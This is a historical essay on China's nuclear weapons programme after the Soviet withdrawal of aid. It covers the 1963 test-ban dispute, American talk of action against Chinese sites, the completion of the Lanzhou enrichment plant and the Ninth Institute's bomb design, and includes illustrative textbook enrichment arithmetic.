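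The aid had never made China very obedient, so Moscow had limited influence to lose by withdrawing it. China turned down the radio station and the fleet, shelled Jinmen and delayed handing over the Sidewinder while it was still expecting a model atomic bomb by rail. In return for the aid, China had mostly given public support, such as its endorsement of the Soviet proposal to suspend tests in December 1957. Even that support was weakening before the aid stopped, if Arkhipov's account of China's silence in 1958 is correct.

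After the recall, China openly opposed Soviet arms control efforts. In September 1960, Khrushchev called for complete disarmament at the United Nations. On 14 October, the Chinese foreign ministry told its embassy in Moscow, with copies to all its other missions, that China could not possibly agree while "imperialism" still existed. When Moscow informed Beijing in August 1962 that it was discussing a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons with the Americans, China protested in three memoranda. It warned that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty that took away its right to arm itself against American nuclear threats.

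Moscow may also have lost some of its insight into the programme. Soviet engineers had worked inside the Chinese plants until 1960, but none were there by 1963. In July of that year Khrushchev told Western visitors that he did not know how fast the Chinese were progressing and doubted that they would explode a bomb within a year or two, although he had reasons to play down the danger to them. The Chinese exploded one fifteen months later.

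### The quarrel over the test ban

Moscow said it had withheld the model for the sake of a test ban, which took another four years. On 25 July 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. China had never tested a bomb, and a first test would have been much harder to carry out underground, so the treaty suited the powers that already had bombs.

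China rejected the treaty within a week. On 31 July its government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965). It proposed instead that all heads of government meet to discuss the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The Soviet government replied on 3 August, calling the Chinese statement "impudent", according to the CIA's *Bloc Survey* (1963), a digest of communist broadcasts and newspapers. It also said that Soviet rockets protected every socialist country, including China.

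On 15 August the Chinese government made the secret public, announcing that on 20 June 1959 the Soviet Union had "unilaterally" torn up the agreement of October 1957 and refused to give China a sample bomb and the data for making one. This exaggerated what the letter said, since Moscow had withheld one item and offered to go on helping with the rest, but it was a fair enough account of the whole period up to August 1960.

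In its reply of 21 August, the Soviet government did not deny the refusal, but accused China of publishing defence secrets of the socialist countries and distorting the facts. It defended the refusal on principle, arguing that it could not oppose nuclear weapons for West Germany while supplying them to China. According to a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, it also told readers worried about the treaty's limits that the Soviet Union could still test underground, add to its stockpile and use its weapons against an aggressor.

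The 1959 decision did help here. Moscow could sign the 1963 test ban treaty with the West and campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons without having to explain why it had given China a model bomb. The treaty also put China in an awkward position among the newly independent states of Asia and Africa, most of which disliked nuclear testing. But China refused to sign, so it was not bound by the treaty, and it exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in 1964.

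### The American approach to Moscow

The American government hoped that the Soviet Union could help stop the Chinese bomb as well as embarrass China. President Kennedy told his National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that the main purpose of a test-ban treaty was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to trace what followed. On 23 January Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat and former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy that if the two powers agreed on a treaty, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development". He added that they could threaten to destroy the Chinese plants if necessary.

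In April the American military chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to force China into a test ban. The options ranged from propaganda and sabotage to a naval blockade, air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs' acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, thought open force was unrealistic. China might sign under pressure and then ignore the ban, and the United States had to expect retaliation if it acted alone. Soviet cooperation, however, could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly accepted a ban.

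Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 May and suggested a private exchange of views on the Chinese programme. Dobrynin preferred to talk about the multilateral force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control that would give West Germany a share in decisions about their use. He said Moscow would find it harder to deal with China's ambitions as long as that plan existed.

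Some American officials were ready to make this concession. Arthur Barber of the Pentagon wrote a paper on measures ranging from Soviet political persuasion to joint American and Soviet air strikes, but he thought Moscow would consider none of them unless Washington gave up or greatly changed the multilateral force. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up the force at a cabinet meeting, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), William Foster, the head of the American arms-control agency, brought up in June an "accidental" bombing of the Chinese sites, arranged with Moscow.

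Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the treaty. On the 15th Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would take action to limit or prevent the Chinese programme, or accept American action to do so. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant an attack. Bundy later dismissed the discussions of force as mere talk, but the papers that Burr and Richelson found include requests for plans of attack, so at least some officials took the idea seriously.

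Harriman reported from Moscow, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, that he had raised the subject of China with Khrushchev whenever he could and had got nowhere. Khrushchev denied that a Chinese bomb would threaten the Soviet Union. He predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had one, since the countries without such weapons were the ones that shouted loudest. He also said that he could not isolate China over the test ban while France refused to sign as well. Harriman had begun to suspect that Khrushchev planned to get as many countries as possible to sign, leaving China alone in refusing. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, had told him much the same, saying that if "all 130 countries" joined, the poorer ones would put great pressure on Beijing.

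Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev had little choice. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and some of Khrushchev's colleagues were unhappy about the quarrel. He could not be seen plotting with the Americans against another communist state. His calm about the bomb was probably partly feigned. When Western visitors asked whether China might one day aim its weapons at the Soviet Union, he answered evasively.

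The Americans had also overestimated what Khrushchev could do. In a University of Chicago thesis, Wang (2020) argues that Washington pursued the test ban partly to use the influence Moscow still had over China. Hughes (1963), the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted that much of that influence was left. He wrote in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet Union had already done almost everything it could, short of drastic measures, to slow the Chinese programme, and that recalling the specialists had probably done the most damage. He thought Soviet aid had ended altogether in 1959 rather than 1960, but this error hardly affects his conclusion.

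Hughes could find only one substantial step left for Moscow, which was to stop its exports to China, above all of oil, and persuade its allies to do the same. But trade between the two countries had already fallen so far that a boycott would do China little extra harm, and the Soviet Union would take the blame for it. Hughes did not expect Moscow to use force unless China became much more belligerent and its weapons much more advanced. On 10 October 1963, eight weeks after China had made public what Moscow had once promised it, Kennedy asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, when China would have the bomb. Gromyko said that he did not know, and that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese".

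## How did China finish the uranium plant at Lanzhou without Soviet experts?

When the last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, the Lanzhou enrichment plant was mostly built, while China's plutonium reactor was little more than a foundation. The government concentrated its people and materials on Lanzhou, and the plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium on 14 January 1964.

### Why uranium came first

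Of the 30 nuclear projects in the Soviet agreements, 21 were still unfinished in September 1960. Fourteen of these lacked complete designs, and nine had stopped entirely because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived, so at least two had both problems.

The uranium route to bomb material was much further along than the plutonium route. According to the official Chinese history, in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation, the Lanzhou plant had a fairly complete set of machines. Designers had finished 60 to 70 percent of the construction drawings for the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan, in the desert further west, but the Soviet Union had sent only a small part of the reactor's equipment, mostly bulky outer parts. None of the main pumps, heat exchangers or fuel channels had arrived.

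The Second Ministry therefore made uranium its "first line" and stopped building the reactor, though research on the reactor's parts continued. Ichikawa also thinks the state of the two sites helps explain why China gave priority to a uranium bomb. China was in a severe economic crisis and could hardly have rushed both projects at once. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), dated 16 July, set aside more resources only for nuclear work.

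### From an afterthought to a building site

China had originally planned to make plutonium before enriched uranium, but it reversed the order. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, traces the Lanzhou plant to talks in Moscow in April 1956. The Chinese delegation had not meant to ask for an enrichment plant because it thought one would cost too much and use too much electricity. During the talks, the delegates realised that a complete nuclear industry needed one. They recalled references to a small American plant that made about 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a day and cost about $500 million, and thought China could afford something similar. Their request surprised the Soviet side, which two days later offered recently retired diffusion machines that needed only modest repairs. The agreement of 17 August 1956 included the plant.

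During a financial crisis later that year, China considered postponing the plant or asking the Soviet Union to enrich Chinese uranium instead. In March 1957 it decided to keep the plant but make it much smaller, because it wanted an independent nuclear force. If it had relied on Soviet enrichment, it would have had no plant to finish in 1960. If Zhang's dates are right, China had decided to build the plant before the 1957 accord, which secured the equipment for an existing plan.

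A committee of eight inspected 11 possible sites in four provinces over the winter of 1956–57. It preferred one on the outskirts of Lanzhou, where another ministry had been preparing for two years to build an aircraft factory. The nuclear industry took over the land on 29 September 1957. The following January, a Chinese group went to Leningrad to work on the preliminary design with Soviet engineers. The two sides argued over and revised many points of the design at a conference that opened in Beijing on 30 May 1958, and Song then approved it. Builders had started on the outlying works that spring, and they began the main building in September.

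The Soviet Union would not let Chinese trainees into its diffusion plants, so China built a diffusion laboratory at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Work on it began in September 1958, and it opened in early 1960. Soviet experts came to Beijing to train Lanzhou's future staff in the laboratory. The refusal may have protected Soviet secrets, but it left China with a training centre after the experts had gone.

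### The rush of late 1959

After Moscow's letter of June 1959, the Second Ministry wanted to learn as much as possible from the Soviet engineers before they left. In October the plant's managers set out to install the first diffusion machines by the end of the year. The Soviet specialists on site thought this was impossible because the main building was unfinished.

The builders completed the building on 18 December. The specialists inspected it and said it was too dirty for the machines, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with many contaminants. They expected the cleaning to take more than a month. The managers sent in more than 1,400 people, who washed, wiped and polished the building for 24 hours, finishing with white cloths. According to the official history, the specialists were astonished and at first suspected a trick, but then joined in toasts to Mao Zedong's political methods.

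The cleaning is plausible, although the toasts sound like propaganda. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015) gives the plant's floor space as 36,300 square metres, so each person had only about 26 square metres to clean, plus ditches, platforms and equipment bases. Workers installed the first group of machines on 27 December.

The official history probably overstates the importance of this early installation when it credits it with a "decisive role" in finishing the plant on schedule. The Soviet engineers estimated that the cleaning saved a little over a month. The five supervising the installation left China on 8 July 1960, so they had about six months to work on it instead of five. The rush to finish the building may have saved more time, but nobody knows how long construction would have taken at an ordinary pace.

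Those months were still valuable because Moscow was cutting off other help. Nie (1960) told Mao on 3 July that Soviet cooperation in defence science had already ended and that Moscow was delaying or ignoring its obligations under existing agreements. The Soviet engineers at Lanzhou were still working that week, and by the time they left, 595 Chinese managers and technicians had a preliminary understanding of gaseous diffusion.

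Chinese politics also put the plant at risk. In the spring of 1960, during a national campaign for technical innovation, some employees removed electrical equipment from the main building to try out improvements. Mao said that a child must learn to write block characters before cursive script, and the managers took this to mean that the staff should master the Soviet equipment before changing it.

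### More than 10,000 leaks

The remaining Soviet experts left Lanzhou on 3 August. Their Chinese colleagues went with them to the railway station or the airport. The experts had taken some important technical documents home or burned them.

Many of the Chinese staff had studied the machines, but none had run a diffusion plant. Some doubted they could do it, and with the country in economic crisis, some thought of going back to their villages to farm. Gansu province and the city of Lanzhou supplied the plant with coal and electricity, and its workers with cooking oil and meat.

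In January 1961 Yuan Chenglong, a vice-minister of the Second Ministry, moved to the plant and organised more than 20 teams to inspect it. They found 1,395 problems, but also found that the design was sound, the main building was well made and the main machines were all there. Some important components had never arrived from the Soviet Union, so the government ordered Chinese factories to make them.

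Much of Chinese industry helped finish the plant. Eighty-one organisations in 22 cities supplied more than 400,000 instruments, devices and components, and 237 factories gave priority to another 14,000 pieces of electrical and other equipment. These figures show how much the nearly finished plant still needed, but they are a poor measure of how much Soviet technology China had to replace, because they include ordinary parts as well as difficult ones.

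The hardest job was making the plant airtight. Uranium hexafluoride gas had to flow through thousands of machines and kilometres of pipe with more than 10,000 joints. Any air leaking in would bring moisture, which reacts with the gas to form a corrosive acid and a solid that can block the membranes. The plant's vacuum team replaced more than 5,000 valves and sealed more than 10,000 leaks. It also dealt with several hundred cracks in the main machines. The machines were second-hand, so some of the cracks may have been there when they arrived.

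Before letting in the uranium gas, the staff had to treat the equipment with fluorine, which forms a thin layer that protects the metal from the gas. If the fluorine entered too quickly, it could burn the membranes, and if the treatment was poor, the membranes would not let enough gas through. The staff first tried the treatment in December 1961, on a small number of machines of different models. They tested single machines before groups, small machines before large ones and light loads before heavy ones, and they rehearsed each major step.

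These trials gave them operating procedures they had been unable to learn by watching a Soviet plant. On 8 December 1962 they began treating the machines in groups. According to the official history, they treated several thousand without damaging any membranes.

### Making the gas

The plant also needed uranium hexafluoride. Moscow had promised in the 1957 accord to supply enough to start the plant, but according to Zhang, it refused in June 1960 to provide the technology for making the gas. China was planning a large factory to produce it, but that would take years. The Second Ministry therefore told two institutes to build small, simple facilities alongside the factory project, a policy its officials called "riding a donkey in search of a horse".

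The chemists turned a purified uranium compound into uranium dioxide, then uranium tetrafluoride, and finally uranium hexafluoride. An institute for processing uranium ore made the first two, and the Institute of Atomic Energy made the third. The dioxide facility took three months to design and build. The tetrafluoride facility was running two months after work on it began in October 1960.

The institute's test line made 3.4 kilograms of hexafluoride in October 1960, and the pilot facility began trial production in December. The facility had only two furnaces, each about two metres high and less than half a metre across. By October 1963 it had made 18.5 tonnes.

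China began building the full-scale factory at Jiuquan in April 1960. It went into service in November 1963 and sent its first batch to Lanzhou in February 1964, a month after the enrichment plant there produced its first weapons-grade uranium. The pilot facility had therefore supplied the gas that started the plant.

### When to open the valve

A gaseous diffusion plant is hard to start because each step does so little. In practice one pass through a membrane multiplies the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by about 1.002. To go from natural uranium to 90 percent U-235, the ratio has to rise from about 0.0072 to 9, or roughly 1,260 times:

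1.002ⁿ = 1,260, so *n* = ln 1,260 ÷ ln 1.002 ≈ 3,600 steps

This is a minimum, because it assumes that the plant is not yet delivering any product. Engineers call the long chain of machines a cascade. It begins full of natural uranium, and the concentration of U-235 rises slowly at one end as it falls at the other. If the operators take the product out too early, it contains too little U-235 for a bomb, so they need to know how long to wait. They also need to know how the concentration will change if they add machines or one breaks down.

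In 1961 the physicist Wang Chengshu, who led the theory group at the diffusion laboratory in Beijing, began teaching the necessary mathematics to staff from Lanzhou and other organisations. The course lasted about a year and included some professors from Tsinghua University. The laboratory then worked with the Institute of Atomic Energy's computing group, which used electronic computers to calculate how the concentration at each point in the cascade would change over time.

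These calculations became urgent in December 1962, when the government approved a plan to test a bomb in 1964. China had a Soviet start-up scheme, but it would have produced the uranium too late. Theorists at the plant, led by Liu Baoqing and Wang Chengxiao, devised a new one. It divided the machines into nine groups and allowed the plant to begin delivering uranium when only five groups were running. A partly started cascade can reach the same concentration if it has enough steps in a row, though it produces less uranium. The new scheme was expected to deliver the first product half a year earlier. Wang Chengshu and other specialists came to the plant to check it, and the Second Ministry approved it.

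One worry was impurities. Air and other light gases pass through the membranes faster than uranium hexafluoride, so they collect at the end of the cascade where the enriched uranium comes out. The plant had fewer purification steps there than the Soviet design required. The Beijing laboratory calculated that the smaller number would be enough and confirmed this with experiments on a short chain of small machines.

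The first group started in April 1963, according to Zhang, and the fifth that December. Early measurements from the fifth group closely matched the laboratory's curves, which predicted that the concentration would reach 90 percent on 14 January 1964. At 11:05 that morning the operators opened the valves to the product container, and analysis confirmed that the uranium met the ministry's standard. Four days later Mao wrote "very good" on the report. The remaining groups were running by July.

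China probably could not have met its deadline without the new scheme. If the plant had kept to the slower schedule and the later work had taken as long as it did, China would have tested the bomb in the spring of 1965.

### How much uranium did a bomb need?

Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb needs 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The amount of natural uranium required depends on how much U-235 the plant leaves in its waste, which engineers call tails. Assume that the tails contain 0.4 percent U-235, compared with 0.711 percent in natural uranium. All the U-235 that enters the plant must leave in either the product or the tails, so the natural uranium required is:

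15 × (90 − 0.4) ÷ (0.711 − 0.4) ≈ 4,320 kilograms, or 4.3 tonnes

About 4,305 kilograms of this become tails. To find the separative work, engineers give each kilogram a value that depends on its share of U-235, *x*:

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln[*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)]

The value is 1.76 for the product, 5.47 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. The work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what enters it:

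(15 × V of product) + (4,305 × V of tails) − (4,320 × V of natural uranium) ≈ 2,600 separative work units

A plant that extracts more of the U-235 needs less natural uranium but more separative work. With tails of 0.3 percent U-235, the same 15 kilograms would take 3.3 tonnes of natural uranium and about 2,900 separative work units.

The pilot facility's 18.5 tonnes of hexafluoride contained about 12.5 tonnes of uranium, because fluorine makes up nearly a third of the compound's weight. At 4.3 tonnes per bomb, that is enough for 2.9 bombs of the assumed size. The real number was lower, since some uranium was lost in processing and a large amount had to stay in the machines to keep the cascade running. Still, two furnaces in a Beijing suburb had probably made enough gas for the first bomb.

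The pilot facility could supply enough hexafluoride for the first bomb, but not enough to keep the plant running for long, so China needed the full-scale factory to build an arsenal. No Chinese publication gives the plant's early capacity, but in 1971 Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the American wartime bomb project, estimated its initial output at 136 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Zhang calculates that this would take 23,000 separative work units a year with tails of 0.4 percent. At that rate, the plant would produce 15 kilograms in about 40 days. A year's production would use about 58 tonnes of hexafluoride, and the pilot facility had made 18.5 tonnes in three years.

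Lapp based his figure on an American plant. A year later, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Lanzhou's output at 150 to 330 kilograms a year. Zhang reports that China made its first bomb core at Jiuquan in May 1964 and a spare soon afterwards. If each contained 15 kilograms, the plant had made at least 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium within about five months. That fits Lapp's estimate but also a much lower one, especially as four of the nine groups were not all running until July.

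### The membranes could wait

Membranes are the most delicate part of a diffusion machine. They need vast numbers of tiny, uniform pores and must resist the corrosive gas. In 1960 Qian Gaoyun formed a group of 14 at the diffusion laboratory to develop them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Fudan University in Shanghai and the metallurgical and textile ministries later joined the project, and after two years of work China had developed two types of its own.

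The official history reports that workers fitted these membranes in the diffusion machines but gives no date. Most or all of the membranes that enriched the uranium for the first bomb were probably Soviet. Several thousand machines went through the fluorine treatment without losing a membrane, so the plant did not suddenly need replacements. China did not start building a membrane factory until April 1965, and the factory produced its first satisfactory batch in January 1967, more than two years after the test.

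China needed its own membranes to keep Lanzhou running and to expand. It began building a second diffusion plant at Heping in Sichuan province in 1966 and started it up in June 1970. By then Chinese factories could supply membranes for both plants.

Designing a better diffusion machine took longer. Chinese engineers produced the first drawings of a compressor for a large new model at the end of 1964, but they did not settle the final design until December 1979. They had to solve more than 100 major technical problems, and the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that began in 1966, delayed the early work. The new machine was larger than the Soviet ones, so its development time does not show how long copying those would have taken, but it suggests that China could not have finished Lanzhou by 1964 if it had also needed to design the machines.

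### The delayed plutonium complex

The reactor site at Jiuquan stood idle for 22 months. Work resumed on 13 June 1962, after Chinese designers had gone through the Soviet plans, calculated the reactor's behaviour with Chinese materials and redesigned much of the construction work. They then visited 37 factories in 11 provinces and cities to arrange production of more than 500 pieces of special equipment.

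Many of these factories had only a simple diagram to work from. The Shenyang Water Pump Plant had to make an 11-tonne cooling pump with steel walls 150 millimetres thick. A factory in Jilin learned to make graphite pure enough not to absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The fuel plant at Baotou made satisfactory fuel by October 1965.

The reactor project regained priority in February 1965, when the leadership approved faster work because it planned to develop a hydrogen bomb. The reactor achieved its first chain reaction on 20 October 1966, two years after the bomb test, but it still broke down often. Swegle and Yeaw's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* describes an accident on 7 January 1969 in which swollen fuel blocked a channel and melted its aluminium lining. Workers spent 20 hours clearing the channel amid strong radiation. The reactor did not reach its designed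 output until 1975.

China was therefore able to build a production reactor with little Soviet equipment. But the reactor achieved its first chain reaction more than six years after the experts left, whereas Lanzhou had taken less than three and a half years to yield its first product. The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because China deliberately stopped work on the reactor for nearly two of those years. Even without that pause, the reactor would not have been ready before late 1964, and China would still have had to extract the plutonium.

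### Where the accounts disagree

Zhang takes much of his chronology from the official history, published in 1987, so when the two agree, he has often just followed it. He also draws on more recent Chinese publications, which fill several gaps and conflict with the official history in places.

| Event | Official history | Zhang | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries announced in May 1958 | 13 diffusion machines | 13 batches of machines | Batches, since the plant had thousands of machines |
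| First uranium hexafluoride | December 1960 | October 1960 | A test line in October and the pilot facility in December |
| Installation complete at Lanzhou | Main machines more than a year after the experts left; auxiliary systems by November 1962 | All cascades by November 1962 | Everything was in place by November 1962 |
| Lanzhou in operation | January 1964 in one passage, July in another | First product in January, full operation in July | Zhang's version, which explains both dates |
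| Start of work on the Jiuquan reactor | March 1960 | March 1959 in one passage, 1960 in another | March 1960, because detailed construction design began only in April 1959 |

The sources differ by a few weeks on other dates. Swegle and Yeaw write that workers machined the first uranium core in late April 1964, while Zhang gives May. They also mistakenly date the first test to 16 November instead of 16 October.

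A disagreement about the plant's later performance matters more, because it affects estimates of how much uranium China had. Zhang, citing the official history, writes that Lanzhou reached its design capacity by mid-1975. According to the translated chapters, however, the plant had exceeded all its planned targets after improvements in 1964 and 1965, and the Jiuquan reactor reached its designed output in 1975. Zhang may have confused the plant with the reactor, or he may have used a passage outside the translation. He estimates the plant's design capacity at 100,000 separative work units a year, more than four times the figure implied by Lapp's estimate. If Lanzhou was already working at that level in 1965, China could have accumulated bomb material much faster than Lapp's estimate suggests.

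The official history acknowledges the Soviet experts' teaching but presents the plant's completion as a triumph of self-reliance, and it does not mention that the machines had been used before. Ichikawa doubts that self-reliance is the right description, since the Soviet Union had supplied so much of the equipment. At Lanzhou, China had Soviet machines and a largely Soviet design, but its own engineers sealed the system, replaced missing parts, made the gas and worked out a faster way to start the plant. The machines would have produced nothing without this work, though having them spared China from starting where it had at Jiuquan.

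## How did China design and test a bomb without the promised model?

In July 1959, a month after the Soviet letter withholding the model bomb, Zhou Enlai met Song Renqiong and Liu Jie of the Second Ministry during the Chinese leadership's meeting at Lushan. He told them to start from the very beginning, cut less urgent projects and allow eight years for the bomb. The ministry aimed for a breakthrough in three years, command of the technology in five, and bombs in stock in eight, by 1967. A year earlier, while Soviet help was still arriving, Mao had thought ten years would be enough to build atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles.

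China code-named its first bomb 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. In *The Bomb is Back*, a review of three recent books on China's nuclear weapons, Zhao (2026) writes that the name was meant to strengthen the resolve of the scientists and technicians. He adds that most people in China remember the Soviet decision as an undeserved humiliation, and that the usual Chinese account leaves out how much Mao's talk of surviving a nuclear war had alarmed Khrushchev. The name dates the break to 1959, but Soviet engineers kept working at Lanzhou until the summer of 1960.

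### The decision to continue during the famine

By then China was in the middle of a famine that killed at least 30 million people. According to Zhao, many government officials opposed continuing such an expensive programme, which drew on the whole country's industry. Chinese state media now praise the leaders who kept it going, so the opponents' arguments are much less well known. The Central Committee settled the matter in July 1961 by ordering the country to concentrate resources on the nuclear industry.

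Even within the nuclear programme, the bomb took priority over other work. China had started designing a nuclear submarine in 1958 and had a first draft of the reactor design by June 1960. The government then left the submarine out of its construction plans and kept only a small research team on it until 1965.

The bomb builders were short of food too. Their main research base was being built in Qinghai province, on a plateau more than 3,000 metres high, where lorries had to bring in even the sand and stone. The state sent soybeans, meat and vegetables from other parts of the country. These were not enough, so the base assigned 1,500 officials and workers to farm, hunt and fish, according to the official history in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service translation.

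In September 1962 Liu Jie, by then the minister, and two of his senior managers proposed testing a bomb within two years. The leaders of the Ninth Institute debated the proposal for a week. On 10 October they sent Nie Rongzhen a schedule that allowed 15 months for the engineering design and 21 months for all the preparations, provided they got the buildings, staff and equipment they needed.

The leadership created the Central Special Committee the following month to see that they did. Zhou chaired it, and the other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. Unlike the institute, the committee could give orders to a railway or a power company. It approved the transfer of more than 120 experienced engineers, scientists and skilled workers to the bomb project. It also assigned parts of the Qinghai base to the ministries responsible for railways, electricity, construction and telecommunications.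 The base needed another 100,000 square metres of buildings in 1963.

### What the designers had to start from

The Ninth Institute had expected to study a finished Soviet bomb, and in 1958 its staff helped build their offices and a storehouse for the model in under three months. When they began research on the bomb in early 1960, they had no model and very few documents.

Accounts differ on how little information about the bomb the Soviets gave China. *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology* (Wu, Wang and He, 2025) says that a Soviet adviser described a bomb to the ministry's leaders and gave them a few figures aloud, but not the equations or methods of calculation. A biographical article, *Deng Jiaxian*, likewise says the work began from incomplete information given in a single lecture. The official history says that the staff learned what they could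 from foreign publications and from data the Soviet Union had supplied for building the Qinghai base. But the Soviet lecturers of 1958 remembered copying out much of their material for their listeners.

Each side had a reason to remember events as it did. Wu and his colleagues belong to the institute that carries on the design work, and their article is a tribute to one of its heroes. The Soviet lecturers were answering Chinese complaints that they had held back. But both versions may be largely true. Most of the people doing the calculations in 1960 had only just left university and are unlikely to have heard the lectures. A few senior officials and scientists may have learned a good deal, but only some figures and a rough description reached the young staff.

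Deng Jiaxian, who led the theorists, had them compare the two known types of atomic bomb. They concentrated on the more difficult type because it needed less uranium, and continued some work on the simpler one in case they failed.

### Nine calculations and one doubtful figure

The institute's superiors told the theorists to start by working through the Soviet example. If their results matched the Soviet figures, they would know their methods were sound.

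The first calculation began in April 1960 and took about a month. The institute had no electronic computer, so the staff used hand-cranked and electric desk calculators. They split into three shifts, with one calculating, one analysing the results and one resting. One result was very different from the Soviet figure.

They suspected that their calculation steps were too coarse, so they refined the steps and repeated the calculation twice, but the gap remained. Experienced scientists arriving from other parts of China tried other approaches. After nine calculations, the Chinese results agreed well with one another but still not with the Soviet figure.

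This led to a long argument. The nine matching results could all have rested on the same mistaken assumption, and the Soviet figure came from people who had built and tested a bomb. Peng Huanwu, the deputy director responsible for theory, refused to let his staff move on merely because their own numbers matched, and wanted to know why they differed from the Soviet figure.

Zhou Guangzhao joined the institute in May 1961, after his return from Dubna. He checked all nine calculations with a hand calculator and found nothing wrong. He then worked out the most that the explosives could do. The Soviet figure would have required more, so it could not be right. According to Wu and colleagues, this ended a dispute that had lasted more than nine months. They wrote their article to honour Zhou, but his argument also confirmed the calculations according to the official history. The mathematician Zhou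 Yulin and his group reached the same results with a different method on a computer at the Academy of Sciences, the fastest in China at the time.

Nobody has explained the wrong figure convincingly. The lecturer may have misremembered it, an interpreter or note-taker may have got it wrong, or it may have referred to something else. The institute could have checked the figure if it had received the promised drawings and technical data.

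The lecture notes therefore both helped and hindered the theorists. They gave beginners a real bomb to calculate, which was a much better exercise than an imaginary one. But the beginners could not tell which figures were reliable until they understood the physics well enough to do without them. Wu and his colleagues think the episode taught the institute to treat the bomb as a scientific problem and not just an engineering one.

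### Explosions on a borrowed range

The experimenters could not wait for the theorists to finish. They had no test site, so they borrowed a firing range outside Beijing from the army's engineers and began setting off small explosive charges there in 1960. Some equipment had not arrived, so they improvised. In the evenings they crowded into their barracks to read and go over the day's measurements.

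Wang Ganchang directed this work. His teams had to learn how to make good explosive charges, fire them reliably and record very brief events. They ran thousands of experiments on detonators alone, with help from a college in Beijing, a research institute in Xi'an and a factory. Other groups worked on the electronics and on measurements with neutrons.

The Ninth Institute changed its organisation as it learned what the work involved. It began 1960 with four departments and 13 laboratories. That October it reduced them to six laboratories and a workshop, each devoted to one field such as explosions or metals. At the end of 1962, when it had to turn the research into a bomb, it went back to departments for theory, experiment, design and production.

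According to Zhang, Deng submitted the preliminary theoretical design in March 1963. Deng and Zhou Guangzhao wrote the full version, which was more than 100 pages long, for the Central Special Committee. In 1959 the ministry had hoped for a breakthrough within three years, but the design took a little under four.

Much of the remaining work moved to Qinghai in 1963. The base there was far from ready, partly because the Soviet Union had never sent designs for its neutron and radiochemistry laboratories. Zhou Guangzhao sent a group of young theorists, led by Hu Side, to work there with the experimenters. He told Hu to look for places where theory and experiment disagreed, because one of them must be wrong. Zhou had settled a similar disagreement over the Soviet figure in 1961.

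### Where did the knowledge come from?

Scientists trained in the West had the most influence on the design work. In 1962 the institute set up four technical committees, and Western-trained scientists chaired three of them. Wang Ganchang ran the committee for explosive tests, and Peng Huanwu ran the one for starting the chain reaction. Guo Yonghuai, an expert on fluid flow with a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology, was in charge of preparing the field test.

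None of the scientists had worked on a bomb before, but they had a thorough knowledge of physics and mechanics and experience solving problems on their own. Zhou Guangzhao later said that a main reason for China's speed was that the state had transferred scientists who had already done first-rate basic research and could lead the young graduates step by step from basic physics to the bomb.

The Soviet contribution to the staff is harder to separate. Zhou Guangzhao made his name at Dubna, but he had already been Peng's graduate student in China. His skill at settling complicated calculations with simple arguments may have owed as much to Peng as to Dubna.

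Foreign publications supplied much of the general science. The designers collected what they could on explosions, neutrons and the behaviour of matter under extreme pressure, but found little on some subjects. In 1963 Zhou spent several months on a correction to the theory of matter at high pressure. He could find only a few Soviet papers about it, and he derived it by a simpler method of his own.

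China also bought abroad a few precision instruments that its own factories could not yet make. Zhou Enlai made this a general policy in an instruction from the years of the split, held in the Wilson Center's archive. China was to buy essential technical material from Western countries where it could, obtain the rest by other means, and always rely mainly on its own study.

Some accounts say that in East Germany in July 1959, Qian Sanqiang met Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. According to these accounts, Fuchs may have shared his ideas on hydrogen bombs. Zhang mentions the story only in a note, where he suggests that it might explain an early Chinese idea for a hydrogen bomb. The theorists rejected that idea in 1965 after their calculations showed that it would not work.

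The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the Chinese project mostly independent but says it benefited greatly from Soviet support and Western sources. That seems about right for the design of the bomb. Ichikawa's objection to the story of self-reliance is much stronger for the factories, where China had Soviet machines, than for the Ninth Institute, which had a description and some figures, with at least one mistake in them.

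### How Zhang's book changes the older account

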